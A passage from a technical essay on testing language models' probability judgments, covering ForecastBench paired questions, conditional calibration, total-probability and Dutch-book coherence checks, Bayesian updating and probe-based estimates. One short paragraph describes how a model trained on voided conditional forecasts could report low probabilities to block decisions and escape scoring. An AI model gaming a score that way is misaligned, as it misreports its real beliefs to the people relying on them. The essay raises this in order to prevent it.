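GPT-4o was hardly better on these pairs than a forecaster who always answers 25%. GPT-4 Turbo got a lower Brier score on the pairs than on the standard questions, but its improvement over an uninformed forecast was half as large.

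GPT-4o would probably have done better by multiplying its own answers. If the pairs were made of typical questions and its errors on the two parts were unrelated, multiplying would turn a score of 0.161 on single questions into one between 0.135 and 0.148 on pairs, depending on how well calibrated the single forecasts were. Its actual score was about 0.179, which is worse. The multiplied human forecasts did even better than this calculation would predict, so the pairs may have been somewhat easier than average, which would make GPT-4o's result look worse still.

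The scores do not show what went wrong. GPT-4o's four probabilities may not have added up to 1, may have implied poor forecasts for the component questions, or may have exaggerated how closely those questions were related. Comparing the probabilities they imply for each question with the model's separate answers would help distinguish these explanations, and the benchmark has the data to do this.

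### How far the comparison with people can be trusted

Karger and colleagues argue that assuming independence underestimates human accuracy, because people who saw a pair of events could have allowed for the connection between them. This is plausible for experts, but multiplying separate human forecasts also avoided some mistakes. People asked for the probabilities of all four combinations might have given figures that did not add up to 1, or overestimated a combination that made a good story. The models had to produce the joint forecasts themselves. The comparison therefore shows that the models' joint forecasts were worse than multiplied human forecasts, but not how well people would have done at the same task.

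The reported precision is also too high. Adding the pairs narrowed the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval from a width of 0.040 to 0.019, although they had made no new forecasts and no further events had occurred. Part of the reduction may reflect the lower scores on pairs, but the statistical tests also treat each question as independent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but consider it unlikely to affect their conclusions, because the questions come from many fields and sources.

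That defence works better for the standard questions than for the pairs. The dataset forecasts in the comparison correspond to roughly 83 pairs drawn from only about 106 standard questions, so many questions must appear in more than one pair. Each pair also contributes forecasts for several dates, and these forecasts are likely to be right or wrong together. Even so, overlap alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.08 against 0.18.

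### Newer models

These results describe models from 2024, and ForecastBench no longer seems to test pairs. Conference slides from ForecastBench (2025) list 500 standard and 500 combination questions per round, but *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) lists only 250 market and 250 dataset questions. Dominus gives the same numbers for August 2026.

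Models have improved greatly on the remaining questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best systems had probably caught up with the human experts, whose forecasts dated from 2024. But that result concerns separate events, so it does not show whether newer models have also improved at judging how often two events occur together.

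Success on market questions is especially weak evidence about pairs, because models on the main leaderboard can use the market's current forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and that 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs of the same models with and without the market price. The median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while always forecasting 50% would score 50.

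Copying market prices is less useful for a pair of events, since there is usually no market for the combination. A model could multiply the two prices, but the result would be right only if the events were independent. Testing the model on related events, such as a recession and a fall in share prices, would show whether it can improve on that product.

A tester can still use the current rounds for such a test by pairing related questions, collecting the four probabilities and the two separate forecasts before the outcomes are known, and scoring them once both questions resolve. Giving the model both market prices and scoring the product of the prices alongside the model's answers would show what the model adds to the prices.

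## Measuring calibration on implications and conditional claims

When a model writes "A implies B", the claim can be one of two kinds, which need different tests. A may entail B, as "the museum is in Vienna" entails "the museum is in Austria". Or B may only be likely if A is true, as in "if the pilots strike, the airport will close".

If A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, so there is no long-run share of cases for a confidence to match. A tester can ask whether A entails B and mark the reply right or wrong, like any other single claim. The entailment otherwise requires only that the model's confidence in B be at least as high as its confidence in A. A tester can check this on two-step questions without knowing whether A or B is true.

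The claim about the airport is an uncertain conditional with its own probability, P(B|A), and a model's estimate of that probability can be checked against outcomes. If a model gives 0.7 to many such conditionals, B should turn out true in 70% of the cases where A is true.

### Why the material conditional is the wrong target

An answer key that marks "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false scores the material conditional. Suppose P(A) is 0.1 and P(B|A) is 0.2. In 1,000 cases, A is true in 100, and B is also true in 20 of those. The material conditional is false only in the other 80, so its probability is 0.92. A model that assigns it a probability of 0.92 is perfectly calibrated by this answer key, but anyone who relies on B when A is true will be wrong 80% of the time.

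The answer key also barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. Suppose two models both correctly assign A a probability of 0.1, but only the first is accurate about what follows from A.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in B if A is true | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Implied confidence in the material conditional | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Expected Brier score on the material conditional | 0.0736 | 0.0785 |
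| Expected Brier score on B when A is true | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The probability of the material conditional is 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)), so any error in P(B|A) is multiplied by P(A). When P(A) is 0.1, an error of 0.7 shrinks to 0.07. The rarer A is, the less the score depends on the model's estimate of P(B|A). This is a serious problem for warnings about side effects or equipment failures, where A is rare and the conditional matters most when A happens.

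When A is rare, the material reading also gives a high probability to both "if A then B" and "if A then not-B". In the example, these probabilities are 0.92 and 0.98. The corresponding conditional probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1.

### Asking for a conditional probability

If a tester asks how probable "if A then B" is, the model's answer depends on how it interprets the sentence and may not be the probability it assigns to B given A. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) compared three questions about the same 144 conditionals. In one, the model had to suppose that A was true and rate the probability of B. In the other two, it saw the whole sentence "if A, then B" and rated either its probability or its acceptability, meaning how appropriate the sentence seemed in context.

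The conditionals came from an earlier psychological study and covered 12 everyday scenarios. In some, A supported B, as in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned." In others, A counted against B or had nothing to do with it. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" can have a very high conditional probability, but it sounds odd because the socks make no difference to the TV.

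Orth and colleagues tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, all released in 2024. If the models had judged "if A, then B" by conditional probability alone, their ratings of it should have closely matched their ratings of B supposing A. Without examples in the prompt, raising P(B|A) from 0 to 1 increased the rating of the conditional by an estimated 0.65 for Llama 70B, but only 0.21 for Qwen 72B. Qwen 72B's ratings were also 0.30 higher when A supported B than when A was irrelevant to B, compared with a difference of only 0.01 for Llama 70B.

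People's ratings in the earlier study depended on both conditional probability and relevance, and did not differ significantly between questions about probability and questions about acceptability. The models combined the two factors less consistently, and the larger models' ratings were not always closer to people's. When the prompt included worked examples, all four models rated a conditional's probability 0.05 to 0.12 higher than its acceptability.

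To measure P(B|A), a tester should therefore ask the model to suppose A and then ask only about B. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses the wording "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following", then states A and asks for the probability of B. This wording also makes clear that the model should treat A as certain, even if it would otherwise doubt A.

### Scoring only the cases in which A happens

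The test works like Adams's bet on a conditional, which is called off if A is false.

1. Choose pairs of A and B before either outcome is known, and write down how to settle each one.
2. In a new conversation, ask for the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. In another, ask for the probability of B without the supposition.
3. Once A is settled, void the forecast if A is false.
4. If A is true, wait for B and score the forecast in the usual way.
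5. Report how many forecasts were void as well as how many were scored.

Suppose a tester collects 200 forecasts of the form "if the regulator approves this drug by June, the company's share price will be higher in July". The regulator approves 60 of the drugs, and the share price rises in 45 of those cases. If the model gave every conditional a confidence of 0.8, its confidence was 0.05 too high on the 60 cases, and its Brier score on them is 0.19. If the tester had also counted the other 140 conditionals as true, 185 of the 200 would have been true, and the model would have looked underconfident by 0.125.

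Comparing the conditional forecasts with forecasts made without the supposition shows whether the condition gave the model any useful information. If the model gives each price rise a confidence of 0.6 when approval isn't mentioned, those forecasts score 0.21 on the same 60 cases, so the supposition improves the score by 0.02. For Mark's socks and his television, the two forecasts should be equal, so even perfect calibration on the conditional would not show that the model's forecasts reflect any connection between them.

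### When the method rewards honest answers

Let c be the forecaster's real conditional probability for B and q the probability it reports. If void forecasts count as zero, the expected penalty is

P(A) × [c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q²] = P(A) × [(q − c)² + c(1 − c)]

The expected penalty is lowest when q equals c. P(A) changes the size of the penalty but not the best answer, so the forecaster does not need to adjust for the chance that A is false. If A is very unlikely, however, the incentive to report c accurately is weak. With P(A) at 0.01, reporting 0.9 when c is 0.2 adds less than 0.005 to the expected penalty.

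The argument assumes that the report does not affect whether A happens. Suppose a company asks a model for the probability that a new product will succeed if launched, and launches only products given at least 0.4. If the model's estimate is 0.5, reporting it leads to a launch and an expected penalty of 0.25. Reporting 0.1 instead prevents the launch, so the forecast is void and receives no penalty. A model trained to minimise this penalty could learn to report low probabilities for any project whose outcome is hard to predict. The tester can avoid this by withholding the scored forecasts from whoever decides about A until the decision is final.

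A model can also improve its average score by choosing which conditionals to answer. The tester should therefore give every model the same pairs and treat a refusal differently from a void forecast.

### The cost in sample size

Forecasts are void when A is false, so the tester must collect more pairs than can be scored. If B is true in about half of the cases in which A is true, the tester needs about 96 scored cases to measure that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The lower P(A) is, the more pairs the tester must collect to reach that number.

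| P(A) | Pairs needed for about 96 scored cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 192 |
| 0.2 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 960 |
| 0.01 | 9,600 |

These figures are for one point on a reliability diagram, so a diagram with five equally filled bins needs five times as many pairs.

Choosing conditions that are nearly certain reduces the number of void forecasts but makes the test less informative. If P(A) is 0.9, P(B|A) cannot differ from P(B) by more than 0.1, so a model could do well while ignoring the condition. A better way to avoid wasting pairs is to also ask for the probability of B if A is false, so that every pair gives one scored forecast. With P(A) at 0.5, 200 pairs would give about 100 scored forecasts for each condition. The tester should draw a separate reliability diagram for each.

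### How selection distorts the result

If the tester finds cases after the event, B may have influenced which cases were recorded. Suppose 100 companies announce mergers and the share price falls sharply in 20 cases. Newspapers cover all 20, but only 20 of the other 80. A tester who collects mergers from the newspapers will find a fall in half of the cases. A model that correctly gave each merger a 0.2 probability of a sharp fall will look underconfident by 0.3.

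A deadline can have a similar effect. A tester who stops after a month scores only the cases in which A happened quickly, and B may be more or less likely in those cases than when A takes a year. The supposition should therefore include the deadline, as in "suppose the bill passes by 31 March".

A different problem arises when someone chooses whether A happens. In one of Potash's examples, technicians charged 500 batteries by either a slow or a fast method. They used the slow method mostly on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. Of the batteries charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But if the technicians had charged every battery slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%.

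The first figure applies when you learn that this battery was charged slowly, and the second applies when you choose to charge it slowly, whichever line it came from. The tester can score the first directly against the recorded outcomes. A model that gives 0.526 for the second is right, but will look underconfident if the tester compares its forecast with the outcomes for batteries that happened to be charged slowly. The tester can score forecasts about actions directly only when the actions were assigned at random. Otherwise, the tester has to correct for whatever influenced the choice.

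### Checking conditionals by total probability

Some errors are visible before any outcomes are known. Since A is either true or false, the confidences must satisfy

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not-A) × P(B|not-A)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, and gives B a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.3 if A is false. By the *law of total probability*, its confidence in B should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it gives B 0.75 when asked directly, the four answers are incoherent.

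The check does not show which answer is wrong. The figures would be consistent if P(B) were 0.60, if P(A) were 0.75, or if P(B|not-A) were 0.6. Changing P(B|A) alone would not work, because it would have to be 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. Outcomes can show which figures are inaccurate. The check can also miss errors, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question passes. A model also passes, whatever probability it gives A, if it gives B the same probability when asked directly, when told A is true, and when told A is false.

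Potash ran this check on seven frontier models in October 2026. Each problem gave the model records from which to infer a hidden fact. In one problem, three sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and the hidden fact was whether one of them, a newspaper, was careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper was careful was 0.258. The plant would close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, so the overall probability of closure was 0.307. The model answered each question in a separate conversation. Potash left out problems with probabilities near 0 or 1 and problems where the hidden fact made little difference, because models would have passed them trivially.

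Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the reconstructed one in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 0.5, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between 0.75 and 0.60 in the earlier example is 0.69. He also asked some questions in three different wordings to estimate how much of the gap persisted when the wording changed.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
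|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, which gives more weight to large gaps, so the two columns of gaps are not comparable. The largest average gap is about 4.5 times the smallest. For the two most coherent models, the average gap corresponds to less than 2 percentage points. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but most of GLM's seems to come from answers that change with the wording. Averaging several answers would reduce that part of the gap, but would leave most of Gemini's.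 The intervals are wide because the estimates of persistence come from only 57 problems.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two best models reasoned the least, although this comparison mixes models from different developers at different effort settings. Potash also compared different wordings of the same question to the same model, and the wordings that led to longer reasoning did not produce smaller gaps.

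The models were almost perfectly coherent on simple calculations with every number given. The gaps were largest when the evidence was described only in words and the target was a conjunction of linked claims, averaging 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Haiku's direct answers on conjunctions tended to be higher than its reconstructed ones, which is consistent with overestimating conjunctions, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

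### Incoherence as a sign of error

Every problem in Potash's test had a correct answer, so he could also compare coherence with accuracy. Incoherent answers were less accurate for all seven models. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

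Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference. The gap is still useful for deciding which answers to check first, but less useful for correcting them. Across all the problems, the reconstructed answer was closer to the truth than the direct one only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. When the gap was above 0.5, the reconstructed answer was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

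Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for reconstruction in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*. They asked frontier models for estimates about a population, then repeatedly split it into smaller groups and asked about each one. By the law of total probability, the weighted average of the group estimates should equal the estimate for the whole population. For example, if a model estimates that 70% of younger adults and 40% of older adults support a policy, and 60% of adults are younger, its overall estimate should be 58%.

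The models broke this rule in many kinds of problem. When they answered on behalf of described groups of people, averages of their estimates for smaller groups were often closer to human data than their direct estimates for the whole group. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy" and conclude that the models contain information about the smaller groups that they do not reliably use when estimating the whole.

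The two studies set different tasks. Potash's models had to infer a hidden fact from a few records, and a mistake about that fact could spoil the reconstruction. Wolf and colleagues asked about groups that the prompt described. Testers should therefore compare both kinds of estimate with known outcomes on their own task before preferring either.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applies the same check to systems that classify text into a hierarchy of mutually exclusive labels. For instance, if "billing" consists only of "refund" and "invoice", its probability should be the sum of theirs.

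### Checking how models update on evidence

Conditional confidences should also change correctly when the model learns something. *Bayes' theorem* gives the size of the change. In odds, which are p/(1 − p), it is

odds of A after evidence E = odds of A before × P(E|A) / P(E|not-A)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a pump having a worn bearing. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to a grinding noise if the bearing is worn and 0.2 if it is not. The noise should multiply the odds of a worn bearing by 4, from 3/7 to 12/7, which raises the probability to 0.63. If the model assigns only 0.5 when asked to suppose that the noise is present, its log-odds have risen by 0.85 instead of 1.39, or 61% of the required change.

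In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from five open-weight families update their probabilities as the theorem requires. In one example, the speaker's favourite author could be William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the evidence after each author's name to calculate how much the evidence should change the odds. They then compared this with how much the model's probabilities for the two names changed after the evidence.

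The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between expected and observed changes over 6,460 combinations. It ranged from about 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters, and rose closely with model size. But a high correlation does not mean the changes are the right size, because a model whose changes are always exactly half the expected size would still get a correlation of 1.

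All the tested models changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence. The slope of observed against expected changes was between about 0.3 and 0.5 for the smallest and largest models in each family, whereas a perfect updater would have a slope of 1. If the evidence should raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.9, a model with a slope of 0.48 raises it only to about 0.74. The cause is unclear, but Imran and colleagues suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences are compared with the names.

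An earlier comparison by Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suggest this may be because the comparison measured errors instead of a correlation, and error measures can penalise models that make more confident predictions. A tester who needs accurate probabilities should still measure the errors too, since the correlation can be high even when a model consistently changes its probabilities too little.

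Imran and colleagues' results apply to models without assistant training, and word probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to beliefs that models state during games and beliefs read from their internal states. It takes the probability of each piece of evidence from the opposing model's action probabilities, so a low score can result from misjudging the opponent as well as from updating incorrectly.

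### Reading conditional confidence from internal states

A tester with access to a model's internal activations can estimate its confidence without asking it for a number. This is usually done with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a statement is true. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes to estimate conditional confidence in two ways.

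- **Direct Conditional:** the model reads "Given A, B", and the probe estimates the probabilities that this conditional is true, false or neither. The probability of "true" is the estimate.
- **Joint-to-Conditional:** the model reads "A and B", and the probe estimates the probability of each combination of true, false and neither for the two statements. The estimate is the share of cases with B true among those in which A is not false and B is either true or false.

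Both methods treat a conditional with a false A as neither true nor false. This avoids the problem with the material conditional, which counts as true whenever A is false. But only the joint method removes those cases from the calculation. Suppose A is true in half of all cases, and B is true in 90% of those. With perfect probes, the direct method would give 0.45, the share of all cases in which A and B are both true, and the joint method would give 0.90, the ordinary conditional probability of B given A.

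The direct figure can therefore be misleading when A supports B. If B is also true in 60% of cases where A is false, its overall probability is 0.75. Learning that A is true should raise this to 0.90, but the direct figure is 0.45. Dies and colleagues prove that a coherent direct figure cannot exceed the overall probability of B. They keep the "neither" cases to measure whether support for B weakens, and they compare the result with a threshold on the same three-way scale.

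They used the estimates to score how stable each belief is. The score is the share of other statements, among those the model does not disbelieve, that leave the belief above the threshold when assumed true. They tested 12 open-weight models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The two methods ranked beliefs similarly, with median rank correlations of 0.78, 0.81 and 0.71 in the three subjects, but the absolute scores differed substantially, with those from the joint method clustered near 1.

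This agreement is between stability scores, not between the conditional confidences themselves. Two methods can rank beliefs in the same order even if one gives much lower probabilities throughout. The joint estimates also changed when "A and B" became "B and A", although the order doesn't affect whether both statements are true.

The direct estimates were rarely coherent with the probabilities of the separate statements. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs met all the conditions exactly, although the typical adjustment needed for coherence was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability. To get a conditional probability from the direct method, a tester can divide the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". In the example above, this changes the estimate from 0.45 to 0.90 (0.45/0.50), which matches the joint estimate.

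## Checking linked confidences without knowing the answers

Outcomes are often unavailable because an event is years away or because checking every claim would take too much work. A tester can still ask a model *linked questions*, whose answers constrain one another by logic or probability, and check whether the model's confidences are coherent. The tester needs to know how the questions are related, but not which answers are right. If a model gives 0.7 to "the merger will go ahead" and, in another conversation, 0.5 to "the merger will not go ahead", the two confidences add up to 1.2 when they should add up to 1, whether or not the merger happens.

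These are the most useful relations to test. The total-probability check on conditionals is another of the same kind.

| Linked statements | What coherence requires |
|---|---|
| A, and not-A | The confidences add up to 1 |
| Several rival answers, exactly one of which is right | The confidences add up to 1 |
| A, and "A and B" | The conjunction is no more probable than A |
| A, B, and "A and B" | The conjunction is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
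| A, B, "A and B", and "A or B" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| A, and a statement B that A entails | B is at least as probable as A |

### Dutch books

Checking these rules one at a time can miss an inconsistency. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of three claims and 0 to the conjunction of any two. For any one pair, these confidences are coherent and imply that exactly one of the two claims is true. This cannot hold for all three pairs, because at least two of the three claims must be both true or both false, so the six confidences are incoherent together.

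A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti covers every such inconsistency. In the theorem, each confidence is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a bettor can buy any of these bets from the model or sell them to it at that price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that earns the bettor a profit in every possible case. For any finite set of statements, a Dutch book exists exactly when the confidences are incoherent.

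Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.60 to "the company will cut its prices" and 0.65 to "the company will cut its prices and its sales will rise". A bettor buys the bet on the first claim for 0.60 and sells the bet on the conjunction for 0.65.

| Case | Profit on A | Profit on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true | +0.40 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Only A true | +0.40 | +0.65 | +1.05 |
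| A false | −0.60 | +0.65 | +0.05 |

The model loses at least 0.05 in every case.

A model can also give a conjunction too low a probability. If it gives 0.9 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.7 to their conjunction, the bettor sells the bets on A and B and buys the bet on the conjunction.

| Case | Profit on A | Profit on B | Profit on "A and B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
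| Exactly one true | −0.10 or +0.90 | +0.90 or −0.10 | −0.70 | +0.10 |
| Neither true | +0.90 | +0.90 | −0.70 | +1.10 |

This time the model loses at least 0.10, which is the distance between 0.7 and the lowest coherent value, 0.8.

A confidence of 0.85 in the same conjunction would also be coherent, although the product of the separate confidences is 0.81. The probabilities could be 0.85 that both claims are true, 0.05 that only A is, 0.05 that only B is and 0.05 that neither is. The model would then be treating the claims as related, which may be right. A difference from the product is therefore not an error in itself, and a test that counts it as one is testing whether the model treats the claims as independent.

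### Measuring the size of an inconsistency

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. Let pᵢ be the confidence in statement i and bᵢ the stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if statement i is true in case j, and 0 if it is false. The bettor's profit in case j is

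Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The bettor chooses stakes that maximize the lowest of these profits, subject to Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1. Linear programming software can find these stakes. The first example above needs two bets of equal size, so its profit is 0.05/2, or 0.025 per unit of stake. The second needs three, so its profit is 0.10/3, or about 0.033.

This profit also equals the distance from the model's confidences to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest change to any single confidence. In the first example, moving each confidence by 0.025, to 0.625, would restore coherence.

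To see why the two figures are equal, suppose the bettor knew the true probability of each case. The bettor would then put the whole stake on the statement whose price was furthest from its true probability, and the expected profit would equal that gap. The probabilities least favourable to the bettor make this largest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can guarantee the profit expected under those probabilities without knowing the true ones. That profit is 0 if the confidences are coherent and positive otherwise, so a Dutch book exists exactly when they are incoherent.

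The profit is hypothetical, since nobody can trade with the model at these prices. It measures only inconsistency, not accuracy, because coherent confidences can still be wrong. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so the measure also depends on the questions. The profit reflects only the worst inconsistency, so two unrelated inconsistencies of the same size give the same profit as one.

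### Guaranteed profits on stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. Each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and forecast the next day's return. Dividing the possible returns at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as "below −1" or "between −1 and 1". Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

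In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by about 0.033. Staking a third of a unit on each event, for the first two and against the third, guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 probabilities coherent would typically have required changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. Rounding cannot explain even the lowest figure, because rounding answers to four decimal places can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

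The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Conjunctions made the inconsistencies worse. In a further test, GPT-OSS-120B received the returns of two stocks and also gave probabilities for 16 conjunctions, each placing the two stocks in particular ranges. Including the conjunctions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average profit in the main test.

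Part of such an increase could come from having more events. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events, four about a single stock and four conjunctions. In the linked sets, the four conjunctions together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities should have added up to that event's probability. In the other sets, the conjunctions were spread across different events. The profit was 0.001 higher on average for the linked sets. In a similar test on the same stock over two days, the difference was 0.002.

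The wording of the request had larger effects. GPT-OSS-120B became more incoherent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some remarks raised the profit about tenfold, and the largest increases came from a user's uninformed guess of "around 70%" and a user's optimism about the stock. The profit fell when the prompt included the share of past returns in each range, but rose when it included a forecasting procedure to follow.

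The method also works for forecasts that nobody can score yet. For single trading days two, five and ten years ahead, average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. These results all come from one kind of forecast. The experiments on wording used only GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because it had seemed particularly coherent in early trials.

### Simpler checks on probability judgments

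Linear programs are unnecessary when a tester wants to check just one rule. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of related events and combined them into sums that should equal zero. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a review that Zhu and Griffiths co-wrote, give this example:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

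Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 to rain, 0.4 to strong wind, 0.3 to both and 0.7 to at least one of them. Given the first two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7 are each possible. But the four answers are incoherent together, because the first three imply that the probability of at least one is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6, not 0.7.

GPT-4's sums differed systematically from zero, in a pattern similar to people's. Its answers also varied when Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, most for probabilities near the middle of the range. Noise alone will therefore produce some gaps, and the largest will be for claims given such probabilities.

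Some newer models rarely rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, which is the simplest error about conjunctions. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested five models for this error in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never made it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it in 5% of comparisons and Mistral Large in 10%.

The number of comparisons behind these rates is unclear. Cho and Koshiyama give the number of items as 50 in one place and as 10 sets in another. Every reported rate is a multiple of 5%, which fits 20 comparisons better than 50. With 20 comparisons, a 10% rate would be only two errors, and a model that makes no errors could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

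Results in ten languages are a little more informative, with error rates averaging 8.5% for Haiku and 0.5% for Sonnet. The questions were translations of one another, however, so these are not ten independent tests. The test also doesn't check the lower limit on conjunctions. A model that gave 0.9 to both claims and 0.7 to their conjunction would pass, even though the conjunction should get at least 0.8.

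The main part of *OptimismBench* tests negation. Sixteen models estimated the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. The two estimates should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, and was above 100% for 14 of the 16. When the scenario stated the probability, every model's estimates added up correctly.

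The total of a model's estimates for success and failure would be the same if the two estimates were swapped, so it cannot show which outcome the model rates as more likely. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average probability of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%. This is better described as a tendency to overestimate whatever the question asks about.

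### A model designed to output probabilities

The company TypeSafe makes Jev, a *typed-decision model* that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model.

The test used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In one part, for example, the label shows whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For every label X, each system had to answer whether the correct label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. Each system also had to choose which of the three labels applied.

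Li and colleagues read Qwen's confidence in two ways. One was the probability it stated, and the other was the probability of "yes" against "no" as the first word of its reply. This is how the answers to "the label is X" and "the label is not X" compared in 480 pairs:

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
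| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent of the three, but it did worse when three statements had to fit together. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's first-word probabilities added up to 0.71.

The totals show a calibration error even without an answer key. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so a third of the statements "the label is X" are true. Jev gave these statements an average probability of 0.380, so its confidence was about 0.047 too high on average. A tester who knows how many statements in a set are true can check the average confidence without knowing which ones they are.

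Li and colleagues tested entailment, not conjunctions. If the label is X, it is not Y, so "not Y" must be at least as probable as "X". Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's first-word probabilities broke it in 14.5%.

The comparison involves only one language model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Other models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

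### Two-step questions

A test of chained answers must link the whole question to its steps. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions from MuSiQue, a dataset based on Wikipedia. One such question might be "Who was mayor of the town where this novelist was born?" The first step is to identify the town, and the second is to name its mayor.

Their main experiment used 1,500 questions and a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, which answered each question 16 times. They ran two tests. The first is based on the product rule and measures

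gap = |confidence in the full answer − confidence in the correct town × confidence in the mayor, given the correct town|

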